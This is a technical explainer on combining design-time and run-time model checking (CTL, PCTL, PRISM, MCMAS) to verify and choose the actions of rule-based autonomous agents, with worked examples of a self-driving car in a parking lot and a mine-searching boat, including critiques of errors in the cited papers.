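# Combining design-time and run-time model checking to choose an autonomous agent's actions

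## Why an agent is checked before it runs and again while it runs

An autonomous agent is a program that decides for itself what a machine should do. For example, an agent might be driving a car through a parking lot in search of a free space when a pedestrian walks towards the car. The agent can drive on, slow down or stop. Anyone who has to trust this car needs to know whether the agent's rules could conflict in any situation, with one rule requiring the car to go and another requiring it to stop. They also need to know which of the actions permitted by the rules is least likely to end in a collision as this pedestrian approaches.

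Engineers can settle the first question before the car leaves the workshop, because the rules stay the same on the road, but the second depends on where the pedestrian is and how fast everyone is moving. Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) at the University of Sheffield built a car and used a model checker for each question, as described in *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*. One checks the rules before deployment, in every situation its model contains (design-time verification). The other runs while the car drives and predicts the outcomes of the available options (run-time model checking).

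### What a model checker does

Model checking automatically tests whether a property holds in every behaviour of a finite model. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues suspect that it appeals to engineers partly because they can explain it to clients as "exhaustive testing", an idea already familiar to most people. In their survey of work on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2018, they counted 32 uses of model checking and three of theorem proving.

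In the model, a state fixes the value of every variable, and a transition links a state to one that can come next. Suppose the car has only two rules: "if a pedestrian is close, do not drive on" and "if there is a free space ahead, drive on". The model then has three variables. "Pedestrian close" and "space free" are each true or false, and "drive on" is unknown until a rule makes it true or false. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The sensors set the first two variables before any reasoning starts, while "drive on" is still unknown, so there are four initial states.

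The checker starts with the four initial states, adds every state that can follow them to its list, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It reaches eight of the twelve states. Three of the initial states cause no conflict. With nobody close and no space free, neither rule applies and nothing changes; a pedestrian alone makes "drive on" false, and a free space alone makes it true. When both are present, both rules apply and give "drive on" opposite values. Modellers usually give such a state two successors, one for each value, as Qu and Veres (2016) do in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*.

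So the property "the rules never clash" is false, and the checker returns a counterexample, which is a path from an initial state to the clash. From this path, the designer can see that the pedestrian rule needs priority. If the search had found no such path, the designer would know that no clash can occur in the model, which no number of test drives could establish. But the guarantee applies only to the model, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from that limit.

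### The agent that holds the rules

The rules belong to a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The parking car might have the belief that a pedestrian is near, the desire to be in a parking space and the intention to get round the pedestrian. All three are stored as data structures, which a translator can turn into the variables of a model.

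A plan lists the actions to take when a trigger occurs and a condition holds. For example, one plan in the Sheffield car activates stop mode when the car detects a pedestrian and the distance is under 3 metres. The agent repeats a reasoning cycle, which takes 100 milliseconds in this car. In each cycle, it updates its beliefs from the sensors, applies the logical rules, selects plans whose triggers and conditions match, and carries out their next actions. The car's agent follows a design called LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent), which has a simple structure so that model checkers can analyse it.

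Sometimes several plans fit the same situation. A component called the plan selection function must then pick one, and a prediction about the pedestrian helps it choose.

### Stating what must and what may happen

The property given to a model checker must be written in a formal language. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express what must or may happen along branching futures. Each of its operators has two letters. The first shows whether the claim concerns all paths (A) or at least one (E), and the second shows whether it concerns every state on the path (G), some state (F) or the next state (X). In the formulas below, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

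- AG ¬(go ∧ stop): the car never has orders to go and to stop at the same time.
- AF parked: whatever happens, the car eventually ends up in a space.
- EF parked: there is at least one course of events in which the car parks.
- EX stopped: the car could be at a standstill one step from now.

The operators also nest. For example, AG EF parked means that the car never reaches a state from which parking is impossible. The two rules above clash when AG ¬(EX go ∧ EX ¬go) fails. This formula means that no state has both a successor in which "go" is true and one in which it is false. It detects the clash because, in that small model, a state has more than one successor only when rules disagree. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues use a longer formula of the same form to cover all the variables in their agent's rules.

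CTL cannot express how likely an event is. The formula EF collision, which means that a collision is possible, is true of practically any car that moves among people, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. Choosing between slowing and stopping therefore requires a model that includes probabilities.

### Adding probabilities

The simplest such model is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). Each state has a list of possible next states with known probabilities that add up to 1, and each step picks one of them at random. For one pedestrian in the parking lot, Al-Nuaimi and colleagues assume a probability of 0.1 of stopping at the sight of the car, 0.6 of walking on in the same line and 0.3 of moving over to walk behind another vehicle. Their full model also has clocks and data variables, but this step on its own is part of a Markov chain.

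A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain, which has only random steps. In each state, one or more actions are available, and each action has its own list of probabilities. The car can choose to drive on, slow or stop, while the pedestrian's reaction is still random. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) calls a complete way of making these choices a strategy. Once the car has a strategy, only the random steps remain, so every event in the model has a definite probability.

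The matching language is PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL. P≤0.05 [F collision] says that a collision occurs with probability at most 0.05. Engineers mostly want the number itself, and for that there are three queries:

- P=? [F collision] asks how likely a collision is when the model is a chain, for instance because the car has already settled on slowing down.
- Pmin=? [F collision] asks for the lowest collision probability that any strategy achieves.
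- Pmax=? [F collision] asks for the highest.

In an invented example, a pedestrian walks into the car's path with probability 0.6. If that happens, the probability of a collision is 0.1 if the car drives on, 0.02 if it slows and 0.005 if it stops. If the pedestrian stays out of the path, there is no collision. The overall probability of a collision, which P=? returns for each action, is therefore 0.06 for driving on, 0.012 for slowing and 0.003 for stopping. When the choice of action is left open, Pmin=? returns 0.003 and Pmax=? returns 0.06. The bound P≤0.05 [F collision] is then false, because Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition requires it to hold under every strategy, and driving on violates it. If the agent's rules forbade driving on in this situation, the bound would be true. The logical rules therefore affect the result of the probabilistic check by determining which strategies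 it has to consider.

Stopping scores best here and would nearly every time, so a car that only minimised collisions might never park. A better query is Pmax=? [¬collision U parked], where U stands for "until". This gives the highest probability of getting into a space without hitting anyone on the way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a query of this form for a robot that must reach a goal and avoid a hazard. A query can also include a step limit, such as F≤10, which means "within ten steps".

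When a model leaves choices open, the minimum collision probability is the best the car can do if those choices are its own, and the maximum is the worst case it has to allow for if they represent things outside its control. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues ask for the maximum probability that the car, on its planned trajectory, comes within a metre of the pedestrian.

### Why neither check is enough

Design-time models grow exponentially with the number of variables, which makes them hard, though not always impossible, to check. By Qu and Veres's count, a rule set with *m* variables that start out unknown and *n* that start out true or false has 3^*m* × 2^*n* possible states. Twenty of each already makes about 3.7 quadrillion. In their tests, the number of reachable states rose from about 5 × 10^11 with 64 variables to nearly 3 × 10^98 with 352. Their checker handled even the largest case because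 it stores sets of states as compressed formulas instead of listing each state. But the test rules were long, regular chains in which each variable sets the next, and compression tends to work well on regular structure.

Compression does not remove the other obstacle, which is that somebody has to put the traffic situations into the model. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues concede that a designer is unlikely to think of them all. Dennis and colleagues go further and hold that exhaustive verification of an autonomous system together with its real environment is impossible, because a coarse model of the world may be far from the truth and a detailed one soon becomes too complex to analyse. They therefore check less, verifying that the agent never *believes* that something bad happens rather than that nothing bad ever happens. A model checker can establish this because it concerns only the agent's decisions,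 but the result does not show whether the agent's beliefs are correct.

If the modelled pedestrian can do anything at all, the model covers every situation, but any car that moves can hit somebody in it, so the verdict is useless. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, makes the general point that when open choices in a model represent what the modeller does not know, requiring the property to hold on all paths may be too strong, since some of those paths cannot occur in reality.

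A run-time check avoids most of this. It needs to model only one pedestrian, at a measured distance and speed, so the model can be small. But it also considers only a narrow part of the situation. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025), a robot builds a temporary model from a snapshot of its immediate surroundings and uses it to plan sequences of two to four manoeuvres around an obstacle. The method keeps the number of states low and assumes that the surroundings stand still, which is not true of a parking lot full of people. Even with moving obstacles in the model, an action that looks safest over the next few seconds can lead the car into a position where every later option is worse. Repeating the check in each cycle helps, but the car cannot undo a move it has already made.

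Another reason the run-time check cannot stand alone, and it seems the most important one, is that it ranks only the actions the rules propose. If a faulty rule has removed "stop" from the list, the checker will rank the remaining actions and return a winner, with no sign that the best option was missing. If the rules contradict each other, there is no definite list to rank. The rules therefore have to be sound before the run-time check begins. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues divide the work on the similar grounds that designers can identify many situations and the rules for them in advance, while the agent evaluates the remaining ones, with their chance events, as they arise.

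### Prediction and monitoring

Run-time model checking differs from runtime monitoring, which compares what has happened with a specification and does not explore possible futures. A monitor reads the execution step by step and, in Bollig's account, gives a verdict of true, false or inconclusive. Take the requirement that the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian. While the car keeps its distance, the verdict is normally inconclusive, since a violation could still happen later. The verdict becomes false only after the car has come too close. A run-time model checker would have assigned a probability to that event beforehand, while the car could still brake.

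*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) contrasts model checking, which considers all possible executions of a model, with monitoring, which considers a single execution of the system. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) concludes that monitoring gives weaker guarantees overall. It adds that a finite record can show that something bad has happened, but cannot properly settle whether something good eventually will. For example, a monitor could detect that the car came too close to someone, but could not establish halfway through the search that the car will never park.

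Monitoring, however, works even where no model of the system exists, and its evidence comes from the real car. A prediction is accurate only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. If the pedestrian actually walks on with probability 0.9 rather than the assumed 0.6, every score in the example above is too low, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

"Runtime verification" usually means monitoring, and Bollig uses it for observation-based methods in general. But *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016), which introduced LISA, uses "run-time verification" to mean run-time model checking, in which an agent queries a model to predict the outcomes of its own choices.

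### When to check and what kind of check

In the Sheffield car, the design-time check is logical and the run-time check is probabilistic. This makes sense because the rules are complete before the car sets off, but the pedestrians' positions are not known until it is moving. The pairing is not necessary, though, because whether a check is logical or probabilistic depends on what it tests rather than when it runs.

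Logical checks can run on board a robot. Qu and Veres intend their consistency check both for programmers, who can apply it to a draft rule set, and for robots, which can apply it while reasoning and gather more sensor data when it finds a counterexample. Chandler and colleagues' method, which also uses no probabilities, runs on a small robot whose computer is a Raspberry Pi. It uses linear temporal logic, which is related to CTL but describes one future at a time. The robot in effect tests the claim that no sequence of manoeuvres gets it clear of the obstacle, and uses the counterexample as its plan.

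Designers have long used probabilistic checks. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) survey about 25 years of applications, including a comparison of two airbag designs against safety standards and reliability studies of spacecraft designs. They also describe mobile robots in offices and care homes that repeatedly solve decision processes as their maps change. Izzo and colleagues used a single model both at design time and at run time. They generated it automatically from the agent's program, in the input language of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. A designer could query the model before deployment, and the agent could query it during a mission, starting from its current state.

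## An agent program built to be model checked

Izzo and colleagues could generate a model directly from an agent's program because they had first designed a simpler kind of program. They started from Jason, an interpreter for BDI agents written in the language AgentSpeak. Jason agents are hard to translate into a model, largely because Java code outside the agent's program makes some of their decisions. The simplified version, LISA, removes most of those decisions.

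The example is a small unmanned boat that searches an area of sea for mines. It sails up and down in parallel tracks and reports suspicious objects to a control centre, where people decide what to do about them. Each track and the water around it form a "block". When the boat finishes a block, it may have missed some patches, and the sea may become too rough at any time.

### How Jason runs a program

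*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) goes through Jason's reasoning cycle to find what makes it hard to verify. Jason first updates the agent's beliefs. Every change in a belief, such as "the sea has become too rough", produces an event, and the event selection function picks one event. Jason then finds the plans triggered by this event and checks each plan's context, the condition that must hold for the plan to apply. If several plans pass, the plan selection function picks one, and the agent commits to it as an intention. Several intentions are usually in progress at once, so the intention selection function picks one, and Jason executes its next action.

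A cycle therefore deals with one event and executes one action. Suppose the boat reaches a waypoint, runs into rough water and finds a missed patch, all in the same cycle. Jason can handle these three events in six orders, and the model checker has to follow all six if the designer has not modelled the event selection function. Jason's default is usually a simple queue, which fixes the order, but the model still has to record which events are waiting. The same applies to intentions.

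The designer could model the selection functions too, but Izzo considers this impractical in his doctoral thesis, *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots* (2017). The functions are written in a different language from the agent's program, and changing them requires understanding Jason's Java libraries. He also counts a fourth selection function, which picks one incoming message per cycle.

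### What LISA changes

LISA handles every event in the cycle in which it occurs and executes the next action of every intention. It therefore needs no function to select events or intentions, and since no event waits for a later cycle, the model does not have to store old ones. Izzo argues that the agent loses little without these functions, because they only determine the order in which things happen and never discard anything. Order can matter if a warning about the sea has to wait behind two other events, but this favours LISA, which handles the warning without that wait. Parallel execution brings a new danger, because two plans can issue opposite commands in the same cycle. Izzo and colleagues give "go left" and "go right" as an example of what a designer should check for.

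LISA represents goals as beliefs, so the model needs only one kind of variable, with one way of updating it. In Jason, both goals and beliefs can trigger plans, and the main practical difference is that Jason deletes a goal once its plan is complete. A LISA program has to delete the belief itself. For example, the boat starts with the belief "Start mission", which triggers its first plan, and the last action of that plan deletes the belief.

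A Jason agent can believe that the sea is rough, believe that it is not, or have no belief about it. LISA's model has only true and false, and a missing belief counts as false. With 20 beliefs, this reduces the possible combinations from 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, to 2^20, or about a million. Izzo's thesis is inconsistent about whether the running agent also stops distinguishing false from unknown. In one chapter LISA drops the distinction, but in the last chapter the agent keeps it and only the model leaves it out. If the agent keeps it, the model may be wrong wherever a plan depends on the agent not knowing something.

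LISA treats messages like sensor readings and accepts only those on a fixed list. Other software on board converts anything else into a single belief that an unknown message has arrived. Without the list, the number of possible messages would be infinite, and so would the model. Finally, LISA's logical rules can change beliefs, whereas Jason's can only help determine whether a plan applies. A rule can therefore replace a short plan, and the model no longer has to track that plan's progress.

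The plan selection function stays, because it does discard something. When the boat has missed a patch, one plan sends it back immediately, while another has it carry on and return at the end of the mission. The two plans have the same trigger and the same context, and the choice between them changes the mission. (Izzo and colleagues propose that the agent make this choice by querying the model, which is the subject of a later section.)

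With these changes, the reasoning cycle has five steps:

1. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors ("percepts"), from reports on how its actions turned out ("action feedback") and from "mental notes", which are beliefs that its own plans add or delete. It also applies its logical rules, which override a mental note if the two conflict.
2. It compares its beliefs with those of the previous cycle. Each change is an event.
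3. For each event, it collects the plans that have this trigger and whose context holds.
4. The plan selection function picks one plan per event, which becomes an intention. If the plan is already running, it carries on from where it was.
5. The agent executes the next action of every intention. A plan whose last action has not yet reported back has to wait.

### The agent as a Markov model

To get from one cycle to the next, the agent needs its current beliefs *B*[*t*] to check contexts, its current events *E*[*t*] to find the plans they trigger, and a list of plan indices *λ*[*t*] to know which actions come next. A plan's index is 0 when the plan is not running and otherwise gives the number of the current action. For an agent with two plans, *λ*[3] = {2, 4} means that in cycle 3 it is executing action 2 of plan 1 and action 4 of plan 2. The state of the agent is then

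*s*[*t*] = {*B*[*t*], *E*[*t*], *λ*[*t*]}.

Each part can take only finitely many values, so the number of states is finite. Izzo and colleagues use this to prove two theorems, both of which assume known probability distributions for percepts and action feedback:

- If all plans have different triggering conditions, the agent can be modelled as a DTMC.
- Any LISA agent can be modelled as an MDP.

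A triggering condition consists of an event and a context. According to the proof for DTMCs, if all triggering conditions are different, each event triggers at most one plan, so the plan selection function involves no choice. The plan indices determine the changes in mental notes, and known distributions cover everything that comes from outside. The outcome of every step is therefore drawn from a known distribution, as a DTMC requires. If two plans share a condition, the agent may have to choose between them. The MDP represents the applicable plans as the options in that state, and what follows the agent's choice is random as before.

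The MDP theorem is useful to a designer who has not yet decided how the agent should choose. PRISM's minimum and maximum cover every possible way of choosing, so a good minimum is guaranteed even if the plan selection function is badly written.

The DTMC theorem has a gap, however, because it requires only that the plans' conditions differ, and different conditions can hold at the same time. In the boat's program, finishing the exploration of a block triggers both Plan 5 and Plan 6. Plan 5 sends the boat back, and its context is that there are missed patches and the sea is not too rough. Plan 6 deletes the note that the boat is re-exploring, and its context is that this note is present. When a boat that is re-exploring in calm water finishes a block and has missed patches again, both plans apply, so the plan selection function has two candidates for one event.

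The theorem needs the stronger condition that two plans with the same triggering event never have contexts that can be true together. A designer can meet it by giving every plan its own event, or by adding "and not re-exploring" to the context of plan 5. This condition takes more work to check than whether two contexts differ, which can be checked by simply comparing their text. Showing that two contexts exclude each other requires logical reasoning, and the answer may depend on which states the agent can reach.

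In the version of LISA in Izzo and colleagues' earlier paper, the agent ran every plan that applied, so there was no choice left and a DTMC was always enough. Under that rule, the boat would have started going back and carrying on at the same time. The later version restores the agent's choice between plans, so it sometimes needs an MDP.

The choice between the two kinds of model depends partly on programming effort. A DTMC usually takes less computation to check, but the programmer may need extra mental notes, rules or longer plans to keep the conditions distinct, and these add states to the model.

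### Writing probabilities into the program

Programmers write LISA agents in sEnglish (short for "system English"), in which ordinary sentences stand for beliefs and actions. A caret marks a belief, a tilde negates it, and a plus or minus sign adds or deletes it. Plan 5 begins with this line:

```
If ^[Block explored] while ^[Areas left unexplored] and ~^[Sea state is too high] then
```

Its four actions park the boat, generate new waypoints, add the note that it is re-exploring, and put it back into drive mode.

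The probabilities go into the same program. If the sea is too rough, for instance, the boat asks the control centre for instructions. Izzo describes the two possible answers as `Continue[0.6,5,2]` and `Abort[0.4,5,2]`. The first number is the share of each answer, the 5 (*μ*) is the average number of cycles until an answer comes, and the 2 (*σ*) is how many cycles earlier or later it can come. If no answer has come before cycle *t*, the probability that one comes in that cycle is

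*P*[*t*] = (*t* − (*μ* − *σ*) + 1) / (2*σ* + 1), for *t* from *μ* − *σ* to *μ* + *σ*.

In this example, the probability of an answer rises from 1/5 in cycle 3 to 1 in cycle 7. If the boat is still waiting in cycle 4, the probability of "continue" in that cycle is 0.6 × 2/5 = 0.24. The average wait under this formula is about 4.5 cycles, not 5, because a later cycle can produce an answer only if the earlier ones did not. A programmer who enters a measured average will therefore get a control centre that answers slightly faster than the real one.

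Percepts need more information because the sea can become rough and then calm again at any time. The programmer gives three numbers for a percept becoming true, three for it becoming false and, if necessary, a list of other beliefs it depends on. For example, "Last waypoint reached" depends on the boat being at a waypoint. Izzo chose the shapes of these distributions as a proof of concept, and any distribution that a few numbers can describe would also work.

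These delays require the model to count cycles if the probability of an answer depends on how long the boat has been waiting. The state in the theorems doesn't include this count, but the PRISM model keeps it in counters. The sea-state counter runs from 0 to 10, so it multiplies the number of possible combinations of values by eleven. The model is still finite, so the theorems hold if the counters are part of the state.

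### From sEnglish to PRISM

A Matlab script translates the program into PRISM's input language in tens of milliseconds. The script only processes text, whereas some earlier tools for other agent languages had to run the agent along every possible path to list its states, which is slow.

The PRISM model has a separate module for each plan, action, mental note and percept. In each reasoning cycle it takes two steps: a step labelled "b" updates all the beliefs, and one labelled "t" updates all the plan indices. This line from Izzo and colleagues applies after plan 5 has told the boat to park:

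```
[t] plan_5=1 & (park_mode=1) -> (plan_5'=2);
```

The variable `plan_5` is the plan index, and the prime marks its value after the step. Once the boat reports that it has parked, the index moves from 1 to 2, and the boat generates its new waypoints. Until then, a second line with the opposite condition keeps the index at 1. When two plans share a triggering condition, as plans 4 and 5 do, the script writes two lines with identical conditions, one to start each plan. PRISM treats this as a nondeterministic choice, which makes the model an MDP.

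The translation does not follow the reasoning cycle exactly. It has no variables for events, so a plan in the model can start whenever its triggering belief is true and the plan is idle, whereas the agent starts the plan only when the belief has just changed. If the sea is still rough after the boat has parked and received its instructions, the model runs the rough-sea plan again, but the agent does not. Plans 5 and 6 are also in separate modules, so the model starts both when both apply, although the agent would pick one. Changes to the script could probably fix both problems, but for now a result about the PRISM model may not hold for the agent.

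### Results for the mine-clearing boat

The boat's program has 10 plans, 4 percepts and 4 actions, which can return 5 kinds of feedback in total. Izzo and colleagues wrote one version for a Markov decision process (MDP) and another, with extra conditions, for a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). They checked both on a laptop, computing the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps, Pmin=? [F≤100 mission_complete = 1]. A DTMC has no choices to minimize over, so its minimum is the probability itself.

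| | MDP | DTMC |
|---|---|---|
| States | 270,268 | 157,072 |
| Transitions | 420,431 | 231,148 |
| Time to build the model | 38.061 s | 38.146 s |
| Time to check the query | 1.901 s | 2.052 s |
| Memory | 10.0 MB | 3.5 MB |
| Probability of success | 0.6357 | 0.6389 |

These models are much smaller than they could have been. The variables in the MDP's code have about 18 trillion possible combinations of values, but the boat can reach only about one in 70 million of them.

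In Izzo and colleagues' figures, the MDP has about 72% more states than the DTMC but took slightly less time to check. This contradicts their statement that the checking time was consistent with the increase in states. The thesis repeats the figures and calls the times "very similar", which is fairer. PRISM stores its models in a compressed form, so the number of states is a poor guide to checking time.

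PRISM spends nearly all of the time building the model, which it has to do only once. Each further query takes about two seconds. That is probably fast enough for a slow boat deciding whether to turn back, but the Sheffield car goes through twenty reasoning cycles in that time.

The success probability means little. Izzo chose the feedback distributions arbitrarily, and a "step" is half a reasoning cycle, so the mission has only 50 cycles. The PRISM code in the thesis also doesn't match the program it is supposed to come from. The probability of the sea becoming too rough is 0.1 in the program but 0.01 in the PRISM code, and the probability of arriving at a waypoint is 0.1 in the program but 0.9 in the code. With the program's numbers, the boat would arrive at far fewer waypoints and would probably complete the mission much less often.

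More seriously, the boat's arrival at a waypoint in the model does not depend on anything the boat does. The program lists no conditions for this percept, so the modelled boat arrives just as often when parked as when moving. Going back for a missed patch therefore cannot delay its arrival at the last waypoint. This may be why the two versions score almost the same, and why Izzo found no obvious advantage in the MDP. Nobody reported the maximum for this query, so it is unclear how much choosing a good plan would help. sEnglish lets a programmer make a percept depend on a mental note such as "under way", and a model meant for comparing plans would need conditions of this kind.

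Izzo also used PRISM to look for mistakes in the program. One rule adds the belief "Error" when the boat has reached the last waypoint but is not at a waypoint. Others add it when the boat is in drive mode and park mode at once, or has orders both to continue and to abort. PRISM calculated a 0.67 probability of an error within 100 steps, and Izzo suspected a fault in the logic that lets conflicting beliefs become true together. The PRISM code suggests a more specific cause. In the model, "last waypoint reached" stays true permanently, while "at a waypoint" becomes false again after a few cycles, so every boat that reaches its last waypoint is certain to end up with an error. The query therefore exposed a mistake that lies at least partly in how the designer described the world.

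### One checker for both stages

PRISM serves both stages here, and it can answer purely logical questions too. To find out whether the agent can ever go left and right at once, Izzo and colleagues ask for the maximum probability that plan 2 is at its first action while plan 4 is at its second:

Pmax=? [F (plan_2 = 1 & plan_4 = 2)]

In a finite model, this probability is 0 exactly when no path leads to the clash. For the boat, PRISM returned 0 for the probability of receiving "continue" and "abort" together.

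This method's weakness is that the designer has to supply a probability and a delay for everything, and the model leaves out whatever those numbers exclude. In the boat's PRISM code, the sea cannot become rough before the tenth cycle. If two plans clashed only when the sea became rough in the fourth cycle, the query would return 0 and the designer would think the program was safe. A checker that works without probabilities can let the sea change in any cycle. The Sheffield group later checked their car's rules with MCMAS, a logical checker of this kind, and kept PRISM for predictions on the road.

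## Checking the agent's rules at design time

Checking an agent's rules without probabilities requires a model that contains only the rules and the values they work on. Qu and Veres call their model a Boolean evolution system. It is a set of variables, each true, false or unknown, with rules that repeatedly update them. They check whether the system is consistent, meaning that the rules never assign opposite values to the same variable, and stable, meaning that repeatedly applying the rules always leads to a point where nothing changes.

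Contradictory rules can halt a system. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from a program that monitors a patient's vital signs. If the patient's consent changes while the program is tracking them outdoors, the program's controller blocks, because one rule requires it to stop tracking but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient.

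### Variables and rules

Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, and an assignment, which sets a variable to true or false. Whenever a is true, the rule a → b sets b to true, and the rule a → ¬b sets b to false. Designers can merge rules that have the same guard, so a → ¬b ∧ c sets b to false and c to true.

Known variables represent what the agent has observed and the action it is considering, and each starts out true or false. Unknown variables represent uncertain observations and future events, and they have no value until a rule assigns one. The model has one initial state for each combination of known values, so ten known variables give 1,024 initial states. The check covers all of them.

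In each step, all rules whose guards are true apply simultaneously, using the values from the previous step. For example, if p is true and the rules are p → q and q → r, then q becomes true in the first step and r in the second. A rule whose guard is unknown has no effect, and a variable that no rule sets keeps its value. All these steps belong to a single reasoning cycle, during which the sensor readings stay the same.

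### What counts as inconsistent

Qu and Veres list three problems that make a system inconsistent:

- a clash, in which two rules apply at the same time and set the same variable to opposite values;
- an overwritten input, in which the rules change a known variable from its starting value;
- a reversed conclusion, in which the rules give an unknown variable a value and later change it to the opposite.

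Qu and Veres then relax this definition, because sensor readings can be wrong and some rules exist to correct them. For example, a robot's camera may identify a book on the table as Tom's, although the robot has information that Tom's book is at his home. A rule can overwrite the camera's reading, and after that nothing changes. They allow overwritten inputs and reversed conclusions as long as the values eventually stop changing. Under the relaxed definition, which applies from here on, a rule set is consistent if it has no clashes.

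Because of this tolerance, the designer has to check stability separately. Under the strict definition, every consistent system is stable. The number of states is finite, so if the values never settle, the system must eventually return to a state it has left. Some variable must then have changed and changed back, which the strict definition forbids. The relaxed definition allows such changes, so a consistent system may never settle.

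### A clash worked out by hand

Qu and Veres's first example has two rules, a → ¬b ∧ c and ¬b → ¬c. The variable a is known, and b and c are unknown. Suppose a starts out true.

| Step | a | b | c | Assignments that apply next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | unknown | unknown | b := false, c := true |
| 1 | true | false | true | b := false, c := true, c := false |
| 2 | true | false | true or false | the same three |

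At step 0 only the first rule applies, because b is unknown and so the second rule's guard, ¬b, is unknown too. Once b is false, both rules apply. The first still sets c to true but the second sets it to false, so the model branches into two successor states.

If a starts out false, no rule applies and nothing changes. The model can therefore reach only four of its 18 possible states. A designer could easily miss this conflict when reading the rules, because their guards share no variables. The conflict appears only after the first rule has made b false.

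### Writing the rules for MCMAS

MCMAS, the model checker that Qu and Veres use, reads models written in a language called ISPL. The whole rule set becomes a single agent, and each assignment becomes one line:

```
b=False if a=true;
c=True if a=true;
c=False if b=False;
```

A separate declaration makes b and c unknown at the start. It does not mention a, so MCMAS begins with both of its values.

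In Qu and Veres's paper, the third line is reversed and reads `b=False if c=False`. With that line, nothing ever sets c to false or b to true, so no clash is possible and MCMAS would approve an inconsistent rule set. The reversal is probably a misprint, but a small slip like this in translation can invalidate the result. Qu and Veres expect that a program could easily do the translation, which would prevent such slips.

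By default, MCMAS carries out only one line per step, even when several apply, according to its user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*. A model with simultaneous updates needs the statement `Semantics=SingleAssignment` at the top, which Qu and Veres do not show. Suppose the statement is missing, and one rule changes c from true to false while another changes b. MCMAS would create one successor for each rule, with c false in one and still true in the other. When checking the consistency formula below, it would then report a clash between rules that do not conflict.

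### The two formulas

For each variable, Qu and Veres define the labels B (it is true), D (it is false) and K (it is unknown). With *n* variables, the formula for consistency is

AG(¬(EX B₁ ∧ EX D₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬(EX B*ₙ* ∧ EX D*ₙ*)).

This extends the parking car's formula, AG ¬(EX go ∧ EX ¬go), to every variable. In the example above, the formula fails at step 1 because c can be true or false at step 2.

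The formula for stability is longer. If the first *m* variables are unknown at the start and the others are known, it is

AF((AG B₁ ∨ AG D₁ ∨ AG K₁) ∧ … ∧ (AG B*ₘ* ∨ AG D*ₘ* ∨ AG K*ₘ*) ∧ (AG B*ₘ*₊₁ ∨ AG D*ₘ*₊₁) ∧ … ∧ (AG B*ₙ* ∨ AG D*ₙ*)).

Here ∨ means "or", and AG B₁ means that variable 1 is true now and stays true. Each bracket therefore requires one variable to keep its value permanently, and AF requires every path to reach a point after which no variable changes. Known variables have no K because they can never become unknown. An unknown variable may stay unknown forever, so a rule set that never reaches a decision still counts as stable.

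A designer who wants the strict definition can also check for overwritten inputs. The formula AG(¬(B ∧ EX D) ∧ ¬(D ∧ EX B)), applied to each known variable, means that the variable never changes from true to false or from false to true.

### Faster algorithms

Both formulas make the checker do more work than necessary. Two rules clash only if they make opposite assignments and their guards are true at the same time. Qu and Veres therefore look for pairs of rules with opposite assignments and combine their guards. In the example, a → c and ¬b → ¬c form such a pair, and the combined guard is a ∧ ¬b. The rule set is inconsistent exactly when the model can reach a state in which some combined guard is true. MCMAS must generate the reachable states anyway, so it can look for such a state while generating them and stop when it finds one.

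*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also compares rules in pairs, but it defines two rules as conflicting only if every transition that activates both obeys one and breaks the other. Qu and Veres count two rules as conflicting if they disagree in even one reachable state. Their test seems better for a car, where one moment of contradictory orders could cause an accident.

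Their stability algorithm has three steps:

1. Find every state whose only successor is itself. In these states, the values have settled.
2. Work backwards to find every state that can reach one of them.
3. Check whether this includes all the initial states. If it does, the rule set is stable.

This works only for consistent rule sets, in which every state has exactly one successor, so any state that *can* reach a settled state will reach one. In an inconsistent set, a state might have one path to a settled state and another that loops forever.

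The direct algorithm needs less computation because it runs fewer searches. To evaluate an AG operator, a checker starts with the states that violate the condition and keeps adding their predecessors until it finds no more. The stability formula contains three AGs for each unknown variable and two for each known one. For the largest model that Qu and Veres tested, the formula contains 735 AGs, whereas the direct algorithm needs only one backward search.

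### How MCMAS stores the states

MCMAS stores a set of states as a formula that is true for exactly those states, and stores the formula as a binary decision diagram. The diagram works like a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, in a fixed order, and ends with "in the set" or "not in the set". For the formula a ∧ ¬b, it first tests a. If a is false, the state is not in the set. If a is true, the diagram tests b, and the state is in the set if b is false. These two tests are enough however many other variables the model has, so in a model with 100 true-or-false variables, they describe 2^98 states, or about 3 × 10^29.

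The software keeps diagrams small by merging identical parts and removing tests that don't affect the outcome. Each set then has exactly one diagram for a given order of variables, so the software can easily detect when a search has stopped finding new states. The rules also have a diagram, in which each variable appears twice, once for its current value and once for its next value. MCMAS combines this diagram with the one for a set of states to find the successors of the whole set at once.

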